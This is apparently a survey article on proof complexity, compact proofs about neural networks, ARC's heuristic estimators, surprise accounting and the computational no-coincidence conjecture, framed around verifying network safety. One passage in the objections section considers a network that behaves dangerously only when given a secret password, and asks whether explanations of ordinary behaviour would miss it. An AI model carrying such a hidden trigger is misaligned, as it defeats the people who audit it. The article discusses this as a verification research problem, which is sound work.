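Resolution is a weak system, but three papers from autumn 2026, all written with substantial help from AI, found that several more expressive systems do no better. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, proved the first exponential lower bound for unrestricted resolution over parities, in which a line can also state that the number of true variables in some set is odd or even. Braun's formulas encode the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole among n holes. Pang (2026), in *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials*, extended the method to random 3-CNFs and to systems whose lines are built from polynomial equations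 of a fixed degree. Pang states the result for eight or more clauses per variable, but the bound it rests on holds for any fixed number, including six.

Frege systems are closer to textbook logic. Each line can be any formula, and researchers study restricted versions that limit how deeply a line can nest its operations. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (Conneryd, 2026) covers nesting two levels deep, with operations that compute remainders. It proves that refutations of random formulas with clauses of length about log n must be longer than any fixed power of the formula's size. It also proves that the same method cannot give a similar bound for these formulas with deeper nesting, and that case was open as of the end of October 2026.

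Resolution needs exponential length to refute a random 3-CNF with somewhat fewer than n^1.5 clauses, but *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) gives short refutations from about n^1.4 clauses in a Frege system whose lines can express counting. At six clauses per variable, nobody has ruled out short refutations in ordinary mathematics, which is what compact proofs about networks use. Ruling them out in every possible proof system would imply that P ≠ NP, so it is far beyond what the theorems above establish.

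Uriel Feige conjectured that no algorithm can refute random formulas of this kind in polynomial time when the number of clauses per variable is constant, however large that constant is. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the formula's size. *Searching for Falsified Clause in Random (log n)-CNFs* (2025) describes how other researchers assume the conjecture to show, for example, that some learning problems are hard.

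### Certifying a bound on a random matrix

A proof about a network usually bounds a number, rather than settling a yes-or-no question such as whether a formula is satisfiable. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) studies a numerical problem with a similar gap. It involves a symmetric n-by-n table of random numbers, most of them with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Each row is given a plus or minus sign, and the matching column gets the same sign. The total is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the signs of its row and column, divided by n. The question is how large the choice of signs can make this total.

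For large n, the best choice of signs gives about 1.526. Adding up absolute values, as in the m·e bound, gives roughly 0.8√n, which is 25.5 for n = 1,024. The table's largest eigenvalue, which a computer can calculate quickly, gives a certified bound of about 2, only 31% too high. A moderate calculation thus removes nearly all of the excess in the absolute-value bound.

Bandeira and colleagues argue that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably certify any fixed number below 2, let alone close the remaining gap. If a widely believed conjecture from physics holds, an efficient algorithm can find signs whose value is as close as one likes to 1.526, but it cannot certify that nothing much better exists.

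The reason is that efficient algorithms apparently cannot distinguish ordinary random matrices from matrices built to contain a hidden choice of signs with a total close to 2. A certificate must be valid for every matrix, so an algorithm that cannot detect the hidden signs cannot certify a bound below 2 for the ordinary matrices either. A heuristic estimator that assumes no hidden pattern could return 1.526, which would be right for nearly all ordinary random matrices but wrong for every matrix with hidden signs.

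This hardness result is less secure than the theorem about resolution. It relies on an unproved assumption, roughly that if no low-degree polynomial can distinguish two such collections, no efficient algorithm can. It also concerns the time needed to find a certificate, so it does not rule out a short certificate that is hard to find.

Bandeira and colleagues point to a similar gap for random 3-CNFs. When there are far more clauses than variables, the best assignment satisfies only slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses, and a random assignment does almost as well. Yet results on sum-of-squares, a powerful family of certification methods, suggest that no efficient algorithm can certify that even one clause must fail unless a formula with n variables has well over n^1.5 clauses (a million when n is 10,000).

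### How far the comparison with networks goes

These results are about random objects, and a theorem that holds for nearly all random formulas implies nothing about a particular set of weights selected by training. Training produced the rank-one pattern that made shorter proofs possible for the networks that find the largest number, and even the remainders in those networks were not fully random. A trained network might be easier to prove things about because it has structure to exploit, or harder if its errors tend to push in the same direction.

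A bound on average performance also requires less than a refutation. The 3-CNF with 600 clauses defines a circuit that outputs 1 if an assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise. Proving that its average output is exactly 0 means refuting the formula. But a random formula of this size almost certainly contains 30 clauses, no two of which share a variable. Those clauses really are independent, so only (7/8)^30, or about 1.8%, of assignments satisfy all 30. This proves in a few lines that the circuit's average output is no higher than that.

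An error of 1.8 percentage points may be acceptable in a claim about accuracy, but not in a claim about rare disasters. Random formulas resemble the second case, since the presumption of independence gives a probability of (7/8)^600, or about 10^−35. The comparison with them is therefore most relevant to proofs that a network almost never does something, which are also the proofs that people worried about catastrophic failures most want.

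### Changing the network or the standard of proof

A developer can alter a network to make proofs about it easier, whereas altering a random formula only produces a different formula. Gross sees altering the network as the way to keep using proofs. Some of the small terms in a network do nothing useful anywhere, and further training could push them toward zero. In the example with 1,024 errors, making each error 32 times smaller would reduce the worst case from 10.24 to 0.32, which was the typical total before the change. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he was advising projects that tried to suppress noise this way.

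This would not work for terms that are noise in one calculation but do something important in another, because training cannot set them to zero without losing the useful part. For these, Gross suggests replacing arrangements of directions that happen to work on average with systematic ones, so that a proof can rely on a rule. For example, coding theory gives a way to choose 525,312 directions in 1,024 dimensions so that any two have a dot product of 0, 1/32 or −1/32, and 1/32 is also the typical size for random directions. A proof would only have to check that each direction follows the rule, instead of comparing 138 billion pairs. It is an open question whether a language model could use such an arrangement, even approximately, without performing worse.

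Another possibility is to relax the proof instead of changing the network. Filan suggested calculating a random sample of the entries in a product of matrices and using statistics to bound the rest. Because the entries would be chosen at random, the method would not have to assume that the weights are random. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out how to combine such estimates when several paths through the network share the same matrices.

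This kind of sampling controls averages much better than extremes. If 300 randomly chosen entries are all small, one can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the entries are large. In a 64-by-64 table, 1% is about 40 entries, and a single large one might change an answer. The inference also breaks ARC's working rule for mechanistic estimates, because it assumes that unseen entries resemble sampled ones. Gross would use proofs for the structured parts of a network and some form of sampling or heuristic argument for the rest, and he notes that ARC sees heuristic arguments differently.

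Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, whereas ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, has called them unworkable for large networks. They disagree less than this suggests, because Gross's optimism is about networks that developers change to suit the proof, at considerable expense, for uses where the stakes are extremely high. For models that nobody has trained to be easier to interpret, he doesn't expect useful proofs, except ones that amount to running the model on each input and skipping near-duplicates.

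Some design choices already make proofs shorter. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, uses only a fraction of its weights on each token, so Gross expects a proof about it to be about as long as one for an ordinary model with 40 billion weights, even though it has between 600 and 700 billion. This cuts the computation needed to check each case by a factor of roughly 16 but doesn't reduce the number of cases.

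Gross and ARC largely agree about networks as developers train them now, and the failure of the low-compute bounds even on a one-layer network supports their view. The hardness theorems don't settle the matter for networks designed with proofs in mind, because the purpose of such a design would be to make the network less like a random object. How much performance this would sacrifice is unknown. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case, which would not require redesigning the network.

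## Direct comparison: the same systems explained without proof

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), a draft written during a visit to ARC, estimates the accuracy of a network that picks the largest of ten numbers. Wu presumed independence instead of using a proof. The network reads ten numbers rather than four, but otherwise has the same design, vocabulary and width as the main networks that Gross and colleagues studied. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, describes the draft as an early attempt to turn informal stories about networks into semi-formal explanations.

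### How the estimate works

Wu estimates the network's soft accuracy, which is the average probability it gives to the right answer. The average covers only the roughly 5.5 × 10^17 inputs whose ten numbers are all different.

Like the cubic proof, Wu's method starts by multiplying out the network's matrices to get tables of the attention scores, the effect of copying each token, and the smaller effects of token order and the direct path. Both methods then go through every combination of largest token and last token. For each combination, Wu works out how the attention scores are distributed across the inputs that fit it, whereas the proof checks the worst cases.

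Wu stores a distribution by dividing it into ten equally likely bins and keeping the average of each. To add two unrelated quantities, Wu adds each bin average of one to each bin average of the other, sorts the 100 sums and groups them into ten new bins. With two bins, for example, adding a quantity stored as 1 and 3 to one stored as 0 and 4 gives 1, 3, 5 and 7, which are averaged in pairs to give 2 and 6.

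Up to this point, the bins are the only source of error. The guessing starts when Wu estimates how much attention the largest token gets. Its share is

X / (X + Y_1 + … + Y_9),

where X is the exponential of the largest token's attention score and Y_1 to Y_9 are the same for the other nine. Wu treats all ten as independent. In fact they are related, because no number appears twice. If the largest number is 59, nine independent draws from the 58 smaller numbers would contain an impossible repeat about 48% of the time.

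This presumption also saves work. If the nine terms are independent and have the same distribution, one can find the distribution of their sum by doubling from one term to two, four and eight, then adding the ninth. The number of steps grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens.

Wu then averages over the last token and estimates each of the 64 output scores as a sum of four parts, which come from the largest token, the other nine tokens, the direct path and the last position. The estimate treats these parts as unrelated, although the shares of attention must add up to 1. For the other nine tokens, it also treats a token's share of attention as unrelated to the token's value, although larger tokens get more. Wu then converts the output scores into a probability for the right answer, again treating the scores as independent. To get the overall estimate, Wu repeats this for every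 possible largest number and weights each result by how often that number is the largest.

A proof would have to bound the error from each of these simplifications. Wu leaves them uncorrected and compares the final estimate with the network's measured accuracy.

### What dropping the proof gained

Let v be the vocabulary size, k the number of tokens, d the network's width and b the number of bins. The number of steps is proportional to v³k² for the cubic proof and v²k² + v²d for the sub-cubic proof. For the estimator, Wu gives v³ + v² · log k · b² log b. The v³ term comes only from matrix multiplication, which Gross and colleagues count as v²d. Wu gets v³ by assuming that the width grows in proportion to the vocabulary. If the multiplications are counted as v²d, Wu's method is also sub-cubic.

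| Method | Result | True value | Steps, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic proof | at least 0.914 | 0.9988 | 26 million |
| Wu's estimator | about 0.99992 | 0.99990 | 4.7 million |
| Sub-cubic proof | at least 0.674 | 0.9988 | 0.5 million |

(The steps come from putting v = 64, k = 10, d = 32 and b = 10 into the formulas. The proved bounds are averages over many networks that read ten numbers.)

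The true values differ because the methods don't measure quite the same thing. Gross and colleagues count an answer as right or wrong and allow repeated numbers, which occur in about 52% of ten-number sequences. Leaving out sequences with repeats removes some of the hardest inputs. In the four-token networks, for example, a 63 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 62, so at that ratio nine copies of 62 would outweigh a single 63. But the difference between the true values is far too small to explain the gap between 0.674 and 0.99992.

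Dropping the proof therefore mostly improved accuracy at a given length. Wu's estimator takes perhaps a sixth of the cubic proof's work, and the advantage grows with the vocabulary. It takes more work than the sub-cubic proof on this network, and that work grows at a similar rate with the vocabulary, but its result is far closer to the true value. The explanation is short in both cases. Wu suggests that the advice π could be little more than an outline of how to rearrange the network's equations, so nearly all of the work is in the calculation that follows.

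The close match in the table is weak evidence on its own, because a guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. In a harder test, Wu added random noise to every weight of the same network to make 100 versions with a range of accuracies. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu was somewhat satisfied with this result and was not worried about cherry-picking, because the method has few adjustable settings and Wu had not chosen changes to it based on its performance.

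The heuristic estimate beats the proofs here, but sampling, which people already use, would probably have done as well on the noisy networks with less work. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so 400 random inputs would reduce the typical error to 2.5 points or less. Running the network 400 times takes about 2.7 million multiplications, compared with at least 4.7 million steps for Wu's method.

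Heuristic estimates also involve a trade-off between computation and accuracy. With a single bin, Wu's method tracks only averages, and the step count given by the formula falls from 4.7 million to about 150,000, nearly all for multiplying matrices. However, Wu found that using more bins consistently lowers the estimate, so using fewer would raise estimates that are already too high. One likely reason is that grouping values into bins reduces their spread. In the example with two bins, the variance falls from 5 to 4, and the extreme values that disappear may be the ones that cause mistakes.

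An estimate that takes far fewer than 150,000 steps would have to avoid multiplying out the matrices, and the proofs broke down when they did that. A heuristic estimator could use the rank-one description of the attention scores and presume that the rest is random. In the four-token network discussed earlier, that presumption came far closer to the truth than the low-compute bounds did, so an estimate that takes much less compute could still be useful. But Wu didn't try one, and the copying part of the network has no comparably short description.

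### Scoring an explanation in bits

Length and tightness are two separate scores for a proof, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. In the 2024 post that released Wu's draft, ARC proposed surprise accounting, which measures the corresponding qualities of a heuristic explanation in the same unit. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a coin flip is worth 1 bit and ten in a row are worth 10. The score is

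total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The explanation's own surprise counts what must be true of the network for the explanation to apply. According to Hilton, a fact that already follows from earlier ones adds nothing to this count. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behavior still is given the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of the two surprises is lower.

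ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It has two sets of seven AND and OR gates, with some NOT gates in between. Each set combines all eight inputs in pairs until one value is left, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The gates appear random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
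|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, we treat each output as a fair coin flip, so 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 bits of information, one for each case that a brute-force proof would check.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. If gates are equally likely to be AND or OR, specifying this takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log2(4/3), or 106.25 bits.

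The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. Everywhere else, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the two connections into the final gate, so the pattern adds 15 bits to the total.

It also makes the two halves tend to disagree. The values entering their first gates are opposites, with a correlation of −1. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, their outputs are also opposites. If both gates are the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. With the gates still presumed random, the correlation therefore halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The chance that both halves output FALSE is then (1 − 0.125)/4, or about 21.9%, so the final gate outputs TRUE 78.1% of the time. The remaining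 surprise falls by about 15.08 bits, barely more than the number of bits needed to describe the pattern.

The last pattern is that every AND gate in one half has an OR gate as its counterpart in the other. Describing it takes 7 bits, one for each pair. It means that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE and no surprise remains. This pattern would be of little use without the one in the NOT gates, but together they lower the total from 107.25 to 23. A search that kept a pattern only if it immediately lowered the total by a large amount would have discarded the NOT gate pattern and missed the explanation.

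The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, because it holds whatever the top half does. Any value combined with its opposite gives TRUE, so the proof doesn't have to show that the top half has no pattern of its own. By contrast, suppose that a circuit computes one bit of a cryptographic hash and outputs TRUE for about half of its inputs. Treating the output as random predicts this frequency, and ARC would not expect any explanation to do better. But proving the frequency would probably require running the circuit on nearly every input.

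### Memorized facts and when to stop looking

Some of a network's behavior may have no pattern to find because the network has memorized it. ARC accepts a lookup table, which lists each case with its answer, as an explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If the network generalizes, an explanation of how it does so may have a lower total surprise than the table.

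For example, suppose a network has learned the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the answers are random, a table of them takes 1,000 bits, and no description can be shorter. If 900 of the answers follow a rule that takes 20 bits to state, the explanation can consist of the rule and a list of the 100 exceptions. Specifying which questions are exceptions takes about 464 bits, so the whole explanation takes about 484. That is shorter than the table, but nearly all of it is still the list of exceptions.

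The presumption of independence therefore doesn't shorten the explanation of memorized content, because the explanation still has to include each stored fact that affects the network's answers. A language model that has memorized a great deal would need a correspondingly long explanation.

Surprise accounting also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior, where picking one candidate out of 2^n takes n bits. In the circuit, ARC chose the top half at random and then copied and negated it to make the bottom half. A random circuit of the same shape would meet all 23 conditions with probability 2^−23, so choosing one that does takes 23 bits of optimization. The explanation also totals 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one. A total of 107 bits would have suggested that the explanation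 was missing something.

Hilton gives a related reason not to try to explain everything. Ten bits can specify any of about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, so finding one of them needs no further explanation. A coincidence needs explaining only if it is too unlikely to have turned up by luck, given however many possibilities were searched.

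ARC's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 post that also counts the surprise for some very small trained networks, defines a full understanding as an estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization applied in training. Nobody knows exactly what that number is for a trained network, so the post uses the number of bits in the weights as an upper limit. This limit can be very loose. Wu's network has 8,512 weights, so at 32 bits each, the limit would be about 272,000 bits. Wu uses a budget of roughly one bit per weight, and would reduce it further if the network's behavior didn't depend much on the exact weights.

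Wu strongly suspects that the Max-of-K estimate exceeds even its proper budget, though nobody has done the full count. The estimate's tables have more than 13,500 entries, which is more than the number of weights. The entries are not independent, so their number doesn't translate directly into bits, but reading them one by one hardly compresses the network. Wu proposes predicting the distribution of each intermediate result naively, replacing the prediction with a better one where necessary, and counting only the difference in bits. Wu was unsure whether this would bring the total within budget. So a nearly exact estimate can still fail to count as an explanation by ARC's standard.

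### Objections to the count

In the circuit example, somebody had already checked that the output is always TRUE. A reader of ARC's post asked how surprise accounting would work for a claim that nobody can check, such as that a model never does some dangerous thing. Hilton replied that one could establish a weaker claim by sampling, such as that the behavior occurs less than once in a million inputs, then find the best explanation for that claim and see what probability the explanation gives. In the circuit, he expects the 23-bit explanation to remain the best one for the claim that at least 99% of outputs are TRUE. Calculation supports this expectation, since allowing up to two FALSE outputs reduces the surprise without an explanation only from 256 bits to 241. The 23-bit explanation also shows that there are no exceptions, which sampling could not show.

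This works because one pattern accounts for both the usual behavior and the rare cases. But if a network behaved dangerously only in response to a secret password, the best explanation of its ordinary behavior might leave the password out. In a reply, Hilton suggested adjusting an explanation of overall performance to focus on the rare inputs of interest, and said that, for such events, ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting.

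Another reader pointed out the similarity to minimum description length, an established principle that favors the statistical model with the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Hilton agreed that the basic idea is the same but said minimum description length answers a different question. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, it would select a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the data well but doesn't explain why the original one behaves this way.

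In a later overview of its research, ARC guesses that the best way to communicate structure is through certain kinds of compression, using ideas from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. ARC also explains why a short description is not enough, using the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data from people. AlphaZero has a very short description, consisting of the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, but recovering the weights from it means repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that advice might have to include a series of longer programs that run faster. A count in bits doesn't measure the time needed to find or use an explanation.

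ARC has not answered the objection that the count depends on arbitrary choices. One reader asked why noticing the final OR gate takes only 1 bit, when one must also specify which gate is meant. Hilton replied that the figure assumes a reference class, an imagined collection of circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the class allowed all 16 possible two-input gates, noticing the OR would take 4 bits, as would each of the seven matched pairs, and the full explanation would total 47 bits instead of 23.

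The change matters little in this example. An explanation of 47 bits is still far better than 256, and the optimization needed to pick such a circuit from the larger class also rises to 47 bits, so the stopping rule gives the same answer. A trained network has no obvious reference class, and a different choice could change whether an explanation seems complete. Hilton called this arbitrariness an obstruction to formalizing surprise accounting, and said that a paper ARC was then preparing would explore the problem without resolving it. He also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or rely on subjective ones without precise probabilities.

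ARC still uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network. For practical purposes, it now mostly compares an estimate's error with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute. This standard is easier to work with, and ARC generally considers it an easier goal than full understanding.

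## Conjectures that a short explanation always exists

A heuristic estimator depends on its advice, which so far has come from people who knew what structure to look for. Gross and colleagues had already worked out how networks like Wu's find the largest number, and ARC built its 23-bit circuit around a pattern. ARC's plan requires that whenever a network does something a naive estimate would not predict, some short piece of advice explains it. ARC bases this belief on an informal principle from mathematics and has tried to make it precise in two conjectures, one about circuits and one about estimating averages.

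### Coincidences in mathematics

In 2023 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a no-coincidence principle to explain why mathematicians are so confident of statements that nobody has proved. The principle says that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians see no reason why 3s should make up 11% of the digits of pi, so they believe that the figure is 10%. Eric Neyman of ARC restated the principle for circuits in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), as the claim that if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short deductive argument explains the behavior.

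The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, illustrates what ARC has in mind. The heuristic count of such pairs, with its known corrections, predicts about 750 trillion of them between 10^18 and 2 × 10^18. If the pairs were distributed randomly, the probability of finding none in that range would be about e^(−750 trillion). The conjecture is false only if every range beyond some point contains no such pairs. This argument takes a few lines, and mathematicians find it convincing.

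A proof has been much harder to find. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Other mathematicians soon lowered the limit to 246, where it stayed until Julia Stadlmann of Oxford reached 240 on August 31, 2026. AI quickly improved on her result, as Mackenzie (2026) describes in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*. An AI system from Axiom Math reached 212 on September 3, and OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 186 a few hours later, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026). The conjecture itself, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, was still unproved.

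Some proofs are also too long to be good reasons. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) discusses the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose it failed for some number near 10^20. One could prove this by subtracting each smaller prime from the number and showing that the result is never prime. The number has about 20 digits, but the proof would have about 2 × 10^18 steps. The paper therefore proposes that every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof. ARC's principle is weaker, because it requires only a heuristic argument.

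The first known proof of the Riemann hypothesis was enormous, even though the known reason for it was short. Give each whole number a +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and a −1 otherwise. If these signs behaved like coin flips, the first N of them would add up to something like √N, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the sum never grows much faster than that. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Much shorter proofs may exist, and Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported the same month that a human proof was emerging.

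The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post by Neyman, gives an example in which a naive guess fails. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. As one counts higher, the primes with remainder 3 are ahead most of the time, though one would expect each kind to lead about equally often. Up to 100, for example, 13 primes have remainder 3 and 11 have remainder 1. The heuristic reason is that the balance should hold for a count that also includes squares of primes, with a smaller weight. Odd squares all leave a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves lean toward 3. The standard proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. It also assumes that the zeros of certain functions satisfy no simple linear relation, which is another claim that a pattern is absent.

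### Facts that resist a short explanation

The Hadamard conjecture is harder to reconcile with the principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Above size 2, the number of rows must be a multiple of 4. Mathematicians have built such tables for every multiple of 4 up to 664, and most expect them to exist for all larger multiples too. But they know of no simple argument for this, even a heuristic one.

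The presumption of independence in fact points the other way. One can fill an n-by-n table in 2^(n²) ways, and two random rows agree in exactly half of their places with probability about √(2/(πn)). The obvious relation to correct for is that the rows must all have an odd number of −1s or all have an even number. With that correction, the expected number of Hadamard matrices is about

2^(n² − n + 1) · (8/(πn))^(n(n−1)/4).

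This is below 1 for every multiple of 4 from 44 upward. For n = 100 it is about 10^−970, yet Hadamard matrices of size 100 exist. Some sizes have a short explanation. Four copies of a Hadamard matrix, with the signs reversed in one, form a Hadamard matrix of twice the size, which accounts for every power of 2. Other constructions cover other sizes, but no known construction covers them all. Anyone who accepts the no-coincidence principle must therefore expect either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

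Two old theorems raise a milder doubt. The Basel problem asks for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which equals π²/6. Leonhard Euler's original argument was heuristic. He treated sin(x)/x as if it were an ordinary polynomial, wrote it as a product with a factor for each of its zeros, and compared the x² terms, which gives

1/6 = (1/π²) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …).

This is short, but it relies on the infinite series for the sine, so it may not be as simple as the fact it explains.

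Jacobi's four-square theorem gives the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares, counting different orders and signs separately. The answer is eight times the sum of the number's divisors that are not multiples of 4. For 7, it is 8 × (1 + 7) = 64. A heuristic argument that multiplies together a correction for each prime, like the one used to estimate how many twin primes there are, leads to the same formula. Such arguments usually leave an error that looks random, but here the error is exactly zero for every number. The known explanations of why it is zero are considerably longer than the theorem. Deciding whether this theorem is a real exception to the conjecture that a short explanation always exists would require a formal language for heuristic arguments and a way to measure their length, and nobody has produced these.

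### A conjecture about reversible circuits

ARC's first precise version of the principle, which it formulated in 2023 and Neyman's post made public, concerns reversible circuits. A reversible circuit never gives two inputs the same output, so it merely shuffles the possible strings of bits. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives C and an advice string π, such that

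- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If C behaves like a random permutation, each of their outputs ends in 20 zeros with probability 2^−20, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The probability of getting none is roughly e^(−2^20), or 10^−455,000. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate permutes the eight possible values of three bits. There are at most about 10^70,000 such circuits, so we would not expect any of them to have P by chance.

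Some circuits do have P, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the 20 zeros into 20 ones. The pattern in its gates is obvious. According to the conjecture, every circuit with P has some pattern that a reasonably short π can convey to V.

The calculation assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations, which is a conjecture. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) proves a partial version, in which the outputs for any small set of inputs are nearly independent. Hilton says that ARC would have to abandon its conjecture if P turned out not to be rare, but showing that P is rare requires a much weaker assumption. If the outputs for each pair of inputs are close enough to independent, at most about one circuit in 2^n can have P.

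ARC chose this roundabout property because simpler ones failed. The first candidate was that a circuit's single output is always 1. A verifier could test for that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Also, many natural kinds of random circuit are constant, so a constant output would not be surprising.

The choice of gates matters too. A comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle* points out that circuits made only of Toffoli gates, a common reversible gate, always map all zeros to all zeros. None of these circuits has P, so a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy the conjecture. ARC's suggested distribution avoids this by allowing all 40,320 possible reversible three-bit gates.

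### Why this asks for less than a proof

A circuit without P has a short certificate showing this, which is an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. A circuit with P might have nothing comparable. If V had to reject every circuit without P, whatever the advice, then any π that V accepted would be a short proof of P. Such a verifier exists only if NP = coNP, meaning that whenever "yes" answers to a kind of question have short, checkable certificates, "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think this is false. The conjecture avoids this requirement because its 99% condition lets V accept some circuits without P, as long as few random circuits are among them.

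Neyman's argument that P is hard to decide shows how much this concession helps. For any circuit D with n input bits, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and changes nothing if D(x) = 1 but flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. This circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. If D checks whether x satisfies a 3-CNF formula, proving P means proving the formula unsatisfiable, and for random formulas such proofs are exponentially long in resolution. But V can accept every circuit built this way, whether or not the formula is satisfiable, because a random circuit almost never has this structure. The advice π therefore only has to identify the structure.

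V's acceptance therefore means only that P might hold. In some cases, even a full account of the circuit's structure would not settle whether it does. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no pattern. Only 2^n scrambled strings matter, and each has a 2^−n chance of ending in n zeros, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and presumably must accept the rest too.

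This makes the conjecture easier to believe but less useful. Hilton notes that V could begin by accepting any circuit whose mix of gates is unusual, which explains nothing about P. Neyman thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false. A verifier could also meet a guarantee about 99% of random circuits and still be wrong about every trained network.

### Attempts to settle it

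ARC began with a simpler setting, and Hilton reports that a version of the principle is true there. The setting is graphs with three groups of n points, where each possible link between two groups is present with probability about 1/√n. If n is 10,000, a random graph of this kind has about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. Under the principle, any such graph with well over n^1.75 triangles (ten million in this example) has a short π that can explain the excess to a verifier with only enough time to read the list of links. One such π is a set of weights on the points which shows that the table of links has a larger singular value than a random table would. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons. ARC concluded that the setting was too simple to be informative because it allows so few kinds of structure.

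ARC's evidence for reversible circuits comes only from small experiments. It randomly sampled small circuits with property P, and in each one the structure responsible for P was immediately obvious. The number of possible structures grows with circuit size, so these results are only weak evidence about large circuits.

Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows how to raise the 99% arbitrarily close to the share of circuits without P, given an extra assumption. The method translates a circuit the verifier accepts into a new circuit and runs the verifier again. It assumes that each round catches at least a fixed share of the remaining mistakes. If that share is half, seven rounds reduce an error rate of 1% to below 0.01%, although the bound on the running time rises steeply with each round. Hilton found the strengthened conjecture plausible but saw no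 particular reason to believe the assumption.

De Bona is inclined to think that the conjecture is false, and ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists agree. But refuting it would be hard, because a suitable verifier exists if NP = coNP, so a refutation would also prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. Neyman expects that proving the conjecture is also infeasible, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property in the conjecture by chance. He suspects that the conjecture can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. It remains open, and ARC has not worked on it directly for some time.

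Readers of Neyman's post also objected to the informal principle. One cited Kurt Gödel's theorem that any formal system has provable statements whose shortest proofs are astronomically long, and argued that any language for heuristic arguments would have the same weakness. The same reader doubted that simple programs generally have explanations beyond what happens when they run. Hilton replied that only coincidences too unlikely to be luck need a reason, which excludes most arbitrary facts about programs, such as a program stopping after exactly 100 steps. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection from Gödel's theorem, but nobody has shown that the statements the theorem describes would count as such coincidences.

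Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, he cites the record of mathematics and physics, where surprising results have almost always made sense in the end. That record may be selective, because mathematicians tend to study objects they find elegant, and those may be easier to explain than an arbitrary program or a trained network.

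### The matching sampling principle

A verifier outputs only yes or no, but a safety researcher would want a number, such as the probability of a failure. ARC's more recent conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is about estimating such numbers. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents it as the claim that a mechanistic algorithm can estimate anything random sampling can, and do so at least as well.

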